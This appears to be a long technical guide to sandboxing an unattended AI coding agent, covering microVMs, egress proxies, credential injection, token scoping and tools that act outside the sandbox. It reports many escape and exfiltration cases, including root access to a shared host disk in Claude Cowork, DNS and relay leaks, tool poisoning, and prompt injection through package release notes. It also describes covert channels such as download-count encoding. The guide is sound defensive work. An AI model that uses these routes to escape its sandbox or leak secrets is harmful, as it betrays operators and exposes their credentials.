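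The runtime and the kernel may come from different suppliers, which complicates patching. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Docker's current package contained the fixes for three runc flaws published in November 2025. Ubuntu's own runc package didn't, because its maintainers considered the changes too intrusive, so installing every available Ubuntu update would still have left the flaws in place.

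A filter sometimes protects a server until a kernel patch arrives. In 2026, for example, Docker used system-call filters and Linux security modules to protect containers on unpatched kernels from the Copy Fail flaw. But this only works once somebody knows which part of the kernel to block. Before then, a separate kernel offers more protection, because an attacker who exploited the same flaw inside a microVM would gain control of only the guest.

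Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises that a standard container usually isn't a strong security boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends at least a VM, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary network access and privileges. This setup is sensible for a job that runs strangers' code, but it may be more than a team needs for a script it wrote itself.

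A microVM also removes the need for privileged mode when tests have to start containers. Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, runs a separate copy of Docker inside each VM, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. The agent can start a test database there without access to the host's Docker service.

### The shared disk in Claude Cowork

A VM can have a sound boundary and still expose the host's files. In July 2026 the company Accomplish AI published an example involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. When Cowork ran locally on a Mac, it executed commands in a Linux VM. Anthropic had written that the VM contained the folder the user selected and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

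Accomplish AI found that Cowork shared the Mac's entire disk with the VM, with write access. In The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), its researcher Oren Yomtov described the "entire host '/,' mounted so that only guest-root inside the VM can see it." Anthropic's description was therefore right for the ordinary user that the agent ran as, but not for root in the VM.

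The agent could become root because of CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the Linux kernel code that edits network packets. The VM allowed unprivileged user namespaces, so the agent could reach this code without being root. As root, the agent could read and change any file that the Mac's logged-in user could, including login keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI's researchers say they connected one folder and sent one short message, and the agent did this without a permission prompt.

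The attack did not breach the VM's boundary. It needed no flaw in Apple's virtualisation software, because Cowork had already shared the disk with the VM and only the guest kernel blocked the agent's access to it. For files at least, the design therefore isolated the agent only as strongly as a container would, despite the overhead of a full VM.

Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the folders the user had connected, or at least making the whole-disk share read-only. It also suggested turning off unprivileged user namespaces, tightening the system-call filter and stopping the kernel from loading extra modules automatically. Narrowing the share matters most because an agent that becomes root then gains very little. Yomtov argues that similar kernel flaws appear regularly, so patching this one only helps until another appears.

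According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which keeps the agent's commands off the Mac, but people who choose to run it locally are still exposed. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* now says that sessions run on the company's servers and access the user's files through the desktop app. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users ran local sessions.

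Another, less serious finding concerns Cowork on Windows. The security firm Armadin showed that a program on the host could run commands as root in Cowork's VM and remove the VM's network limits, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host. That is a fair objection, since such a program can usually access the user's files anyway.

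Docker's product has had trouble with sharing too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that programs in the sandbox could write to a host folder that the operator had attached as read-only. Docker had applied the read-only setting inside the guest but not to the underlying share. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a more severe flaw in connections from the guest to sockets on the host. Docker checked that a socket was inside the workspace but looked up its path again when connecting, so a program in the guest could redirect the path between those two steps. Sandlock's supervisor has to avoid the same kind of gap.

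Docker does make one safer assumption than Cowork did, which is that the agent will become root inside the VM. It lets the agent use `sudo` there and relies on the VM's boundary alone to protect the host. An operator who makes this assumption has to check what root could reach from the guest, and would probably notice that the host's entire disk was shared with it.

Even a correctly shared workspace carries some risk, because an agent that can write directly to a developer's copy of the repository can change git hooks and build files that later run on the host. Docker's clone mode avoids this by giving the VM a read-only view of the repository and letting the agent work on a private copy. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including a password file that git ignores. A sandbox with no shared workspace avoids both risks.

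### Which sandbox suits which job

The choice depends mostly on who wrote the code and text the agent handles, and on what an attacker would find on the host.

| Code and text the agent handles | Host | Suitable sandbox | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | Temporary machine with nothing private on it | Unprivileged container or restricted systemd service | A little setup |
| The team's own | Server with other projects or keys | The same, with reads restricted and patches installed promptly | Restarts for kernel updates |
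| Strangers' | Temporary machine with nothing private on it | Unprivileged container, on a machine the team deletes after each run | Renting the machine |
| Strangers' | Server with other projects or keys | MicroVM with no shared host folders, or gVisor if the server can't run VMs | Maintaining a guest image, or slower file access |
| Strangers', on behalf of many customers | Server that the customers share | A separate microVM for each customer | More memory and administration |

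The nightly job belongs in the fourth row because it runs packages that strangers wrote, and the team's server holds other projects. Kata is a good option if the team already has a container image for the job, since it can run that image in a VM. The team would have to remove the `--volume` options from the container command, because each one shares a host folder.

The whole harness should run inside the VM as an ordinary user. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the VM so that it could still help the user when the VM failed to start. At 02:00 there is no user to help, so the job should fail if the VM doesn't start. Once the VM is running, a fixed script clones the repository inside it and then starts the harness. When the agent finishes, the publishing program copies out the changed dependency files and checks them, and the team's server deletes the VM.

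A team that doesn't want to maintain microVMs can rent a small cloud server for each run and delete it afterwards, which moves the job to the third row. The cloud provider's VM boundary separates the job from the team's main server, so an ordinary container is enough on the rented one. The rented server must not hold the team's keys or have access to its office network, because either would put the job back in the fourth row.

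## Controlling network access and credentials

A microVM with no shared folders separates the nightly job from the team's server, but not from the internet. With an ordinary connection, a malicious package can upload everything the job can read without attacking the VM. Tuttle (2026) makes this argument in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out microVMs for running agents' code. The job still needs a connection to clone the repository, download packages and call the model, but it needs to reach only a few destinations, and the credentials for them can stay outside the sandbox.

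### How an egress proxy works

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, only a channel to the proxy. For a container, Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends turning networking off, running the proxy on the host and mounting the proxy's Unix socket inside the container. A VM can use a vsock, a similar channel between the guest and the host.

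When the package manager wants to download something, the following happens:

1. It asks the proxy, by name, for a connection to the package registry. It can't look up the registry's numeric address itself, because name lookups fail inside the sandbox too.
2. The proxy checks the name against its allowlist. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses and logs the attempt.
3. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the address and connects.
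4. It passes data in both directions until one side closes the connection.

Podman's `--network=none`, bubblewrap's `--unshare-net` and systemd's `PrivateNetwork=yes` each remove the sandbox's ordinary network connection. Most programs can't use a Unix socket as a web proxy, so a small relay inside the sandbox listens on a local port and forwards everything to the socket. The environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` point programs to that port.

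Programs can ignore these variables. Most common tools use them, including `npm` and `git`, but Anthropic notes that the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores them by default. A program that ignores them would bypass the proxy on a machine with an ordinary network connection, but it gets an error in a sandbox that lacks such a connection. Vercel's firewall doesn't need the variables, because the host redirects all TCP connections and name lookups through it.

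If the team rents a server for each run, the proxy should be on another machine. The cloud provider's firewall can then block all outgoing traffic from the rented server except to the proxy.

According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, early versions of Anthropic's runtime didn't properly enforce network limits when the list of allowed domains was empty. A sandbox could therefore have had network access even when the operator wanted none. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes the safer behaviour, in which an empty policy blocks everything.

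By default, if Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it shows a warning and runs commands without one, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, so the sandbox's network limits don't apply. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code stop instead.

### Filtering by address, hostname or full request

Rules based on IP addresses work for any kind of traffic and suit a machine with a fixed address on the team's own network. They are less useful for public services, which often change addresses. Vercel's chief technology officer, posting as cramforce, points out that one address can also host many sites. A rule that allows access to the package registry may therefore also allow access to an unrelated site. Refusing to look up forbidden names doesn't solve this, because a program that already contains the numeric address can connect without a lookup.

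Hostname rules are more precise. Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. At the start of a TLS connection, the client normally sends the site's name unencrypted in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Vercel's firewall reads this field, so it doesn't have to decrypt anything. Anthropic's built-in proxy also allows or blocks connections based on the name the client supplies.

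However, the client can supply a misleading name. It sends a second name inside the encrypted connection, where a hostname filter can't read it, and the server uses that name to choose which site handles the request. If the two names differ, a server that hosts many sites may pass the request to one that isn't on the allowlist. Anthropic and Vercel both warn that their hostname filters don't prevent this technique, called domain fronting. Vercel adds that many providers reject mismatched names, so the risk depends on which hosts the operator allows.

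To check the full request, the proxy has to decrypt it. It gives the sandbox its own certificate for the destination, reads the request, and then makes a second encrypted connection to the real server. This only works if programs in the sandbox trust the certificate authority (CA) that signed the proxy's certificate. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a product that installs such a CA automatically.

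| Filter | What it checks | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Numeric address | Other sites at the same address | Updating the list when services move |
| Hostname | The name the client gives | Other accounts on the same host, and domain fronting | Little |
| Full request | Method, path, headers and content | Data hidden in a permitted request | Certificates, and a proxy that can read everything |

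Decryption lets the proxy distinguish downloads from uploads, require the two names to match, and record exactly what left the sandbox. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the proxy logs and refuses every request except GET, the type browsers use to fetch pages. That rule would be too strict for cloning, because git also uses POST requests to fetch code. It also wouldn't stop every leak, since a program can put data in the URL it requests.

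Decryption also causes compatibility and security problems. Some programs keep their own list of trusted CAs and will reject the proxy's certificate until someone changes their settings. Others accept only one particular certificate from a server and won't work with decryption at all. The proxy can read every password and reply that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. Anyone who steals the CA's private key could also impersonate websites to the sandbox. To limit that risk, Cloudflare and Vercel create a separate CA for each sandbox. Vercel also decrypts only connections to destinations whose rules require it.

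Combining different kinds of firewall rules can leave gaps. In Vercel's firewall, address rules and hostname rules apply independently, so code can reach every server in an allowed address range regardless of the hostname list. A rule for one path on a permitted host also leaves the other paths open unless the operator adds a final rule that rejects requests to them.

### What an allowlist lets through

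A hostname filter doesn't distinguish between accounts on the same service. If a package's release notes contain a token for an attacker's account on the team's hosting service, a hijacked agent could push the workspace to the attacker's repository, and the filter would allow the connection. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can give attackers a way to steal data. The model service carries a similar risk because the agent could send data to it using an attacker's key.

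A proxy that checks full requests can prevent this on both services. It can allow requests only to the path of the team's own repository and remove any credential sent from the sandbox before adding the team's.

Wildcards in an allowlist can give a job access to services it doesn't need. Docker's *Security model* notes that its sandboxes allow `*.googleapis.com` by default, which covers many services besides Google's AI models. One of them is file storage that anyone can rent. The team should list exact hostnames and remove any defaults the job doesn't use.

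DNS lookups can leak data even when the firewall blocks every other connection. To find the address for a domain name, a computer sends a query to a server called a resolver, which may forward it to the server responsible for that domain. If an attacker controls the domain, a program can put stolen data in the name it looks up, and the attacker's server can put instructions in its reply.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents and their code, has this gap in its sandbox mode. The security firm BeyondTrust reported it in September 2025, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. Amazon deployed a fix in November but then withdrew it. Instead, it changed the documentation to explain that sandbox mode permits lookups and to recommend a private network (VPC mode) to customers who need stricter isolation. The warning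 is reasonable for new customers, but someone who set up a job under the old description could easily miss it. The nightly job's sandbox avoids the problem because only the proxy can look up names, and it does so only after approving them.

A permitted service may also be able to reach places that the sandbox can't. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through flaws in a package proxy on their allowlist. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an agent can reach anything that is reachable from an allowed destination it can take over. The team should consider what each destination can connect to, as well as what data the agent could send there. Even a private copy of the package registry is a risk if it is on the office network, because an agent that takes it over can attack the team's other machines.

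### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In October 2026 the security start-up AIR disclosed a way to send data out of Vercel Sandbox through a permitted server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR's researchers designed a certificate that a program in the sandbox could send to that server. Handling the certificate made the server send a request carrying the data to another server, which the attacker controlled.

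The flaw lets traffic bypass the network filter by using a trusted server as a relay. For an ordinary permitted host, Vercel's firewall checks the hostname and then passes the encrypted connection through without decrypting it. It allowed this connection because the hostname was approved.

Vercel had no fix when AIR published its findings. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time because "it's unclear for them right now how it's going to be done". Vercel didn't immediately respond when Smalley asked for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

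AIR has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a firewall that checks the plugins and MCP servers agents use (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth*). Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Tuttle had already warned in August that a trusted package service could become a relay.

Until Vercel has a fix, operators could try making the firewall decrypt connections to every permitted host. The firewall would then make its own connection to the server, so a certificate from the sandbox should stop at the firewall. This is an inference from how decryption works, and operators would have to test it. A short allowlist also helps, because the attack needs a permitted server that handles certificates in this way.

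### The nightly job's allowlist

For a team that keeps its code on GitHub, gets its packages from npm and uses Claude Code, the allowlist can change from one stage of the job to the next.

| Stage | Host | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script clones the repository | `github.com` | Fetching the team's one repository |
| The agent works | `registry.npmjs.org` | GET |
| The agent works | `api.anthropic.com` | POST to the address for model calls |
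| The publishing program runs, outside the VM | `github.com` and `api.github.com` | Pushing to the same repository and opening a pull request |

The proxy refuses everything else.

The proxy removes GitHub from the allowlist before the agent starts, so the agent can't push the workspace to an attacker's repository there. The GET rule stops a hijacked agent from publishing the workspace to npm as a package under somebody else's account. The rule also blocks `npm`'s security check, which uses POST to send the registry a list of the project's packages, so the team should turn that check off with `--no-audit` or run it separately.

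The proxy has to decrypt npm traffic to enforce the GET rule. Model calls already reach it unencrypted, because Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting lets the harness send them that way. The proxy encrypts them before they leave the server.

Cloudflare and Vercel suggest opening the network for installation and closing it before untrusted code runs. This works well if a job installs its packages once. The nightly agent may need to download a different version of a package after a test fails, so the registry has to stay open while the agent works. The tests themselves can run in an inner bubblewrap sandbox with no network, which stops a malicious package from connecting to anything during a test. A hijacked agent could start the tests without that inner sandbox, but any network traffic would still have to go through the proxy.

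### Adding credentials at the proxy

Every call to the model service needs a key. Tuttle points out that if the key is in an environment variable, malicious code can copy it to another server, where it remains usable long after the sandbox is gone.

With credential injection, the agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key after approving the request. The agent can therefore use the model service without having access to the key. Anthropic recommends this method, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Docker have built it into their sandboxes. If a harness won't start without a key, the operator can usually give it a placeholder for the proxy to replace.

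For the nightly job, the proxy should run under its own account, `deps-proxy`, which holds the model key. Anthropic lists several existing programs that can serve as the proxy, including Envoy, which can add credentials, and mitmproxy, which can decrypt traffic. Cloudflare's product can also use a different credential for each sandbox. An operator can replace a credential there without restarting the sandbox, because the next request uses the new one.

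Injection protects a credential from theft but not from misuse, because a hijacked agent can still send any request the proxy allows, and the proxy will add the key. In the nightly job, the agent could waste the $5 model budget or send the whole workspace to the model provider, but the data would go to the team's own account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

The risk is much greater if the proxy also injects a GitHub token that can write to the repository. A path rule can limit the agent to one repository, but it can't distinguish a push to a new branch from a push to the main branch, because git puts the branch name in the request body, which simple proxy rules don't examine. Branch protection on GitHub can block the push to main, but the agent might still overwrite a colleague's unprotected branch. It is better to leave the write token with the publishing program, which chooses the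 branch itself.

Injection also depends on the proxy sending each credential only to the right place. In November 2026, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* described a flaw in Docker Sandboxes involving agent kits, packaged agent configurations that third parties can write. After a developer approved a kit once, a later update could make the proxy send the developer's real key to an attacker, even though the key never entered the VM, as Docker had promised.

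The cause was a failure to enforce the destinations the developer had approved. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Versions before 0.55.0, starting with 0.43.0, have the flaw. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations. Anyone who ran an untrusted kit on an affected version should both upgrade and replace the keys. Widespread exploitation has not been confirmed.

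The team can avoid this kind of flaw by keeping the proxy's rules in a file that only an administrator can change, so that neither the repository nor an update to the agent can alter where the proxy sends a key.

### Where to keep a credential

| Location | What can read it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Every process that inherits it | A failing test prints all its variables to the log |
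| File in the sandbox | Every process with permission to read the file | The operator shares a whole home directory |
| Cloud metadata service | Usually any process that can connect to it | The server has more authority than the job needs |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | Nothing inside the sandbox | The proxy sends the credential to the wrong host |

A credential is slightly safer in a file than in an environment variable, because the operator can hide the file from some programs and child processes don't receive it automatically. But credential files are easy to overlook. Anthropic's list of files to keep out of a sandbox includes `.env`, `.npmrc`, `~/.git-credentials` and `~/.docker/config.json`. If a script clones a repository using a URL that contains a token, git also saves the token in `.git/config`, where the agent can read it even if `.git` is read-only.

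Cloud metadata services are a less visible source of credentials. Many cloud providers run one at a fixed address inside each rented server, where programs can request temporary credentials for the role the operator has given the server, so nobody has to store a password on the disk. But the service usually can't distinguish the operator's program from a malicious package on the same machine.

A metadata service can also expose credentials to people outside the server. zabuqasem's *Cracks in the Bedrock* summarises research on Amazon's AgentCore by Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks. AgentCore's metadata service didn't require a session token, a temporary code that a program must request first, so an attacker who could make an agent's web service fetch an address of the attacker's choice could obtain the agent's cloud credentials. Requiring the token blocks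 many such attacks, but malicious code already running on the machine can request the token itself. If the team uses a rented server for the nightly job, it should give the server no role and block the metadata address.

Short-lived tokens can be kept in any of these places. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but not what the thief can do in that time. A stolen one-hour token issued at 02:00 stops working at 03:00. A permanent token would still work when the developer arrives at 09:00, and would keep working until somebody revoked it. An automated attack may need only a few seconds, though, so narrow permissions matter more than a short lifetime.

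### The nightly job's tokens

The job needs one token for cloning and another for publishing. A single token for both would have to grant write access from the start, before the job has any changes to publish.

| | Cloning token | Publishing token |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The team's one repository | The same repository |
| Permitted actions | Read code | Push a branch and open a pull request |
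| Refused actions | All changes | Changing repository settings or automated builds, pushing to main, and approving or merging pull requests |
| Holder | `deps-proxy`, which adds it to the clone request | `deps-publish` |
| Lifetime | 5 minutes, starting just before the clone | 10 minutes, starting after the agent stops |

The times are examples, and a large repository may take longer to clone. Some hosting services issue only tokens with a fixed lifetime, such as an hour. In that case, the job should revoke each token as soon as its step finishes, even if the step fails, because leftover credentials are most likely to go unnoticed after a failed run.

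A token's permissions may be too coarse to enforce every refusal in the table. Branch protection can block pushes to main, but if the permission to open a pull request also allows approving one, the repository should require approval from a person.

The secret used to issue the tokens is more powerful than the tokens themselves, because anyone who has it may be able to create new ones indefinitely. The team should keep it in a small, fixed program that runs under another account and gives `deps-proxy` and `deps-publish` only the token each one needs. `deps-publish` shouldn't hold the secret, because it has to read files that a hijacked agent may have written.

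The model key may have to last longer, since not every provider issues keys for a single run. The team should create a key for this job alone, with the $5 nightly limit enforced at the proxy or by the provider. If the key leaks, the team can revoke it without stopping any other job.

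## Tools and files that act outside the sandbox

The VM and the proxy limit what the nightly job's own processes can do. But an agent can send a request to a program outside the VM, or leave a file that such a program later runs. That program has its own account, files and network connection, so the agent's sandbox doesn't limit it.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company sold time on its computers, and customers could use its compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

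A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and is led to use that authority on the caller's behalf. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which offer tools to an agent, are often in this position.

The nightly specification includes no MCP servers. Suppose the team adds one so that the agent can report failed updates in the team's issue tracker. The server runs on the host and holds the tracker's token, which keeps the token away from the agent. One of the server's tools attaches a file to an issue. A package's release notes then contain a hidden instruction for the agent to attach a colleague's login key.

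1. The model replies with a call to the attachment tool, giving an issue number and the path `/home/maria/.ssh/id_ed25519`.
2. The harness in the VM sends the call to the server through a channel that the operator opened for it. The message contains only a number and a path, so a filter that looks for secrets would find nothing.
3. The server asks the host's kernel to open the path. The kernel checks the server's user ID, not the agent's. If Maria set up the server under her own account, the file opens.
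4. The server uploads the file with its own token, and the tracker accepts it.
5. The agent receives a message that the attachment succeeded.

If the agent had tried to open that path from its shell, it would have got a "no such file" error, because Maria's home directory doesn't exist in the VM. Moving the server into the VM would protect Maria's key, but the agent might then be able to read the tracker's token.

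Hardy's solution was for callers to pass access to a file along with its name. The compiler could then have written only to files the customer could write to. The tracker's attachment tool could accept a file's contents instead of its path, so the agent could attach only what it can already read.

### Where hooks and tool servers run

Harnesses also run hooks, which are commands that start automatically at certain points, such as before each file edit. The table shows the usual arrangement when a harness sandboxes only its shell commands.

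| Component | What starts it | Where it runs | Authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The harness | Inside the sandbox | The job's account, within the sandbox's limits |
| Hook | The harness | Outside the sandbox | Everything the job's account can do |
| Local MCP server | The harness or a gateway on the host | Outside the sandbox | The account that started it, plus any tokens it holds |
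| Remote MCP server | Whoever operates the service | On the operator's machines | Whatever the service and its tokens allow |

The nightly job's whole harness runs in the VM, so its hooks and any servers it starts run there too. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent runs in a microVM, but local MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions, and the agent calls them through a gateway. Docker advises users to treat these servers as trusted host integrations. Someone who chose the product for its microVM could easily overlook that these servers run outside it.

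A sandbox on the team's machine can't confine a remote server, so the team has to limit what the server's token permits. Other services that accept requests from inside a sandbox, such as a scheduler that starts jobs on the host, can also act outside it on the agent's behalf.

### Flaws in published MCP servers

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), the study found ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and tool poisoning in 5.5%. The common faults included poor input checking, missing authentication and too little isolation between tools.

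Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. The harness puts the descriptions of all available tools into the model's context, so a poisoned description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. Removing unused servers is therefore worthwhile even if their code is harmless.

In a newer and much larger census, *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner reported a high-severity problem in 11.1% of the scanned servers. Kraishan then checked a sample of the findings by hand, found that only 56% were real, and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. This is close to Hasan and colleagues' 7.2%, but the two studies counted different kinds of fault, so neither figure confirms the other.

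The scanner also looked for servers that take a credential from the caller and use it in their own requests to another service. Kraishan treats this as the MCP form of the confused deputy. The practice also makes investigations harder, because the other service's logs record the server's actions as those of the credential's owner.

Checking a server once isn't enough, since it may change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. Most of these changes may be harmless, since even a rewritten description counts. The 4.2% that moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name are more worrying. Some had probably just changed hosting company, but an installed client gets no warning of the move, harmless or not. The registry doesn't record versions of the tools' definitions, so it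 can't show when a tool starts doing something else.

A project's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. In Kraishan's model, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a project's GitHub stars lowered the odds of a high-severity finding by only 22%. Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of such a finding, though this correlation doesn't show that the changes caused the faults.

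Servers open to the internet often lack access controls. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to authorise access. A server without OAuth isn't necessarily insecure, because it may check callers in another way or offer only tools that are meant to be public. Padilla also found 687 tools that ran shell commands without access controls, which is much harder to justify.

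Pinning a tool to a reviewed version protects against later changes only if the harness enforces the pin. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (September 2026) reported a flaw that AIR had found in the plugin systems of Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each harness requested the pinned version but didn't check which version it received, so an attacker could substitute another. Automatic updates, which are on by default in Claude Code and Codex, could install the substitute without any action from the user.

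Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI in version 0.146.0. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when the article appeared. Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching it, so a team that still uses it for a background job should move to another harness.

### Files that other programs run

An agent with no extra tools can still affect programs outside its sandbox through the files it writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings from the security firm Pillar. In almost every case, the agent wrote something its rules allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it.

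| Product | What the agent used | Why the sandbox failed | Fix listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, Google's code editor | macOS features that can start programs | The Seatbelt profile allowed everything it didn't forbid | None |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's socket | Docker's service ran work outside the sandbox | Yes |
| Cursor | The Python program in a virtual environment | An editor extension ran it while looking for Python installations | Yes |
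| Cursor | Git settings in a directory not called `.git` | The rules protected only the usual name, and the editor's git extension ran a command from the settings | Version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A git command approved as safe | The rule checked the command's name but not its arguments | Version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the workspace | The harness ran the hook without a sandbox | Version 3.0.0 |
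| Antigravity | A task file for the editor | The editor ran the task later | None |

Cohen and colleagues sort these into four classes: sandboxes that block only what is on a list, project settings that are really code, command rules that check only the command's name, and privileged services outside the sandbox. Project settings are the hardest to deal with because developers want their tools to read them. For example, an editor is more useful if it finds the project's Python installation by itself, but that can involve running it.

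Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. For the Seatbelt finding, it reasoned that an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection. That argument is fair for someone who opens a few familiar projects, but much weaker for an agent that reads strangers' packages every night, because nobody decides whether to trust each new release note. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the other vendors fixed the remaining five findings.

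Two of the Cursor findings apply to the nightly job. The `bwrap` command and the service file make `.git` read-only, but the agent can create a git directory with another name elsewhere in the workspace. If the project uses Python, its virtual environment is also in the workspace. A developer who opens that workspace in an editor to find out why the job failed may run a Python program that the agent has replaced.

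Symbolic links, files that point to another path, cause a related problem. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (July 2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had found six coding assistants that followed such links out of the workspace. Some asked the user to approve an edit to a harmless-looking project file when the edit would change a login or shell start-up file. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the flaw but had no fix at publication. Anthropic disputed that it was a flaw, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It also said that Claude Code had warned about such links since February.

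In the nightly job, the agent can't use a link to read a host file from inside the VM. But if it replaces a dependency file with a link, and `deps-publish` follows that link on the host when collecting the results, the program could copy a private file into the pull request. `deps-publish` would then be a confused deputy itself, so it should accept only ordinary files, not links.

### Projects that act before the user trusts them

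Many harnesses ask whether the user trusts a project before loading its settings. Two flaws in Claude Code let a project act before the user answered. Rashidi checked both against the US National Vulnerability Database.

| Flaw | What could happen before the user agreed | Severity, out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code could run code from the project | 8.8 | 1.0.111 |
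| CVE-2026-21852 | The project could send out data, including Anthropic API keys | 7.5 | 2.0.65 |

Both flaws required someone to open a malicious project. Codex had a similar problem. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* describes how a project's files could specify an MCP server that Codex would start without the user's approval. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.23.0, 13 days after the security firm Check Point reported it.

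These fixes only help when someone is present to answer the trust dialog, and an unattended job has no one to do that. Adversa AI, a security company, found that Claude Code skips the dialog in unattended runs, so an MCP server defined by a project can start without anyone approving it. The server runs as an ordinary process outside the command sandbox. A stranger can therefore supply the server's definition when a pipeline checks changes proposed by strangers.

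The nightly job clones the main branch of the team's own repository, so somebody should already have reviewed its settings. That makes an attack less likely, but a reviewer can miss one line in a settings file. The harness would be safer if it loaded hooks and MCP servers only from a file that an administrator owns, and ignored those defined in the repository.

### Approved steps that add up to a leak

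In July 2026, Novee Security published tests of agents in automated code pipelines, where a new issue or pull request starts the agent and nobody approves its steps. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their vendors' repositories with the default configurations.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the basic pattern, in which an agent reads a bug report, runs commands that the harness considers safe, and posts the output in a public discussion. The harness approved each step separately, so the agent could read a file containing a secret, which is harmless if the contents stay private, and then post the secret publicly.

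*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three flaws that Meged found, one after another, in Claude Code's pipeline. The harness had 23 checks for dangerous commands, but they treated one git option as harmless text when git would read it as the name of a program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's shell access, and Meged got secrets out through read commands that the harness approved automatically.

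The last flaw involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes download counts for each file. Claude Code's web tool could fetch any page on the site without a permission prompt. An agent could encode a secret by choosing which files to request, and the attacker could recover it from the public download counts. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists versions 0.2.54 through 2.1.162 as affected and attributes the flaw to approving the whole site without restricting paths. The nightly allowlist excludes Hugging Face, but npm also publishes download counts, so an agent might be able to leak secrets through its registry in the same way, though more slowly. Keeping secrets out of the VM is a better defence than relying on the allowlist.

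Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of each command it started, but the command could still read them from its parent process through `/proc`. The nightly harness and its tests share an account inside the VM, so a test might be able to read the harness's secrets the same way. It wouldn't find the model key, because only the proxy has it.

The Codex pipeline ran two agents, one after the other, in the same workspace. The first could write to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions, and the second, which had more authority, followed those instructions. The sandbox's list of protected paths covered only the files someone had thought to include. Docker's shared store of agent skills carries a similar risk, because an agent with write access can change instructions that agents in other sandboxes will follow.

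All three vendors responded. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, summarises most of their changes, and Google's advisory gives more detail on Gemini CLI.

| Vendor | Response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Patched each flaw, paid a bounty in each round and assigned a CVE number to the last flaw |
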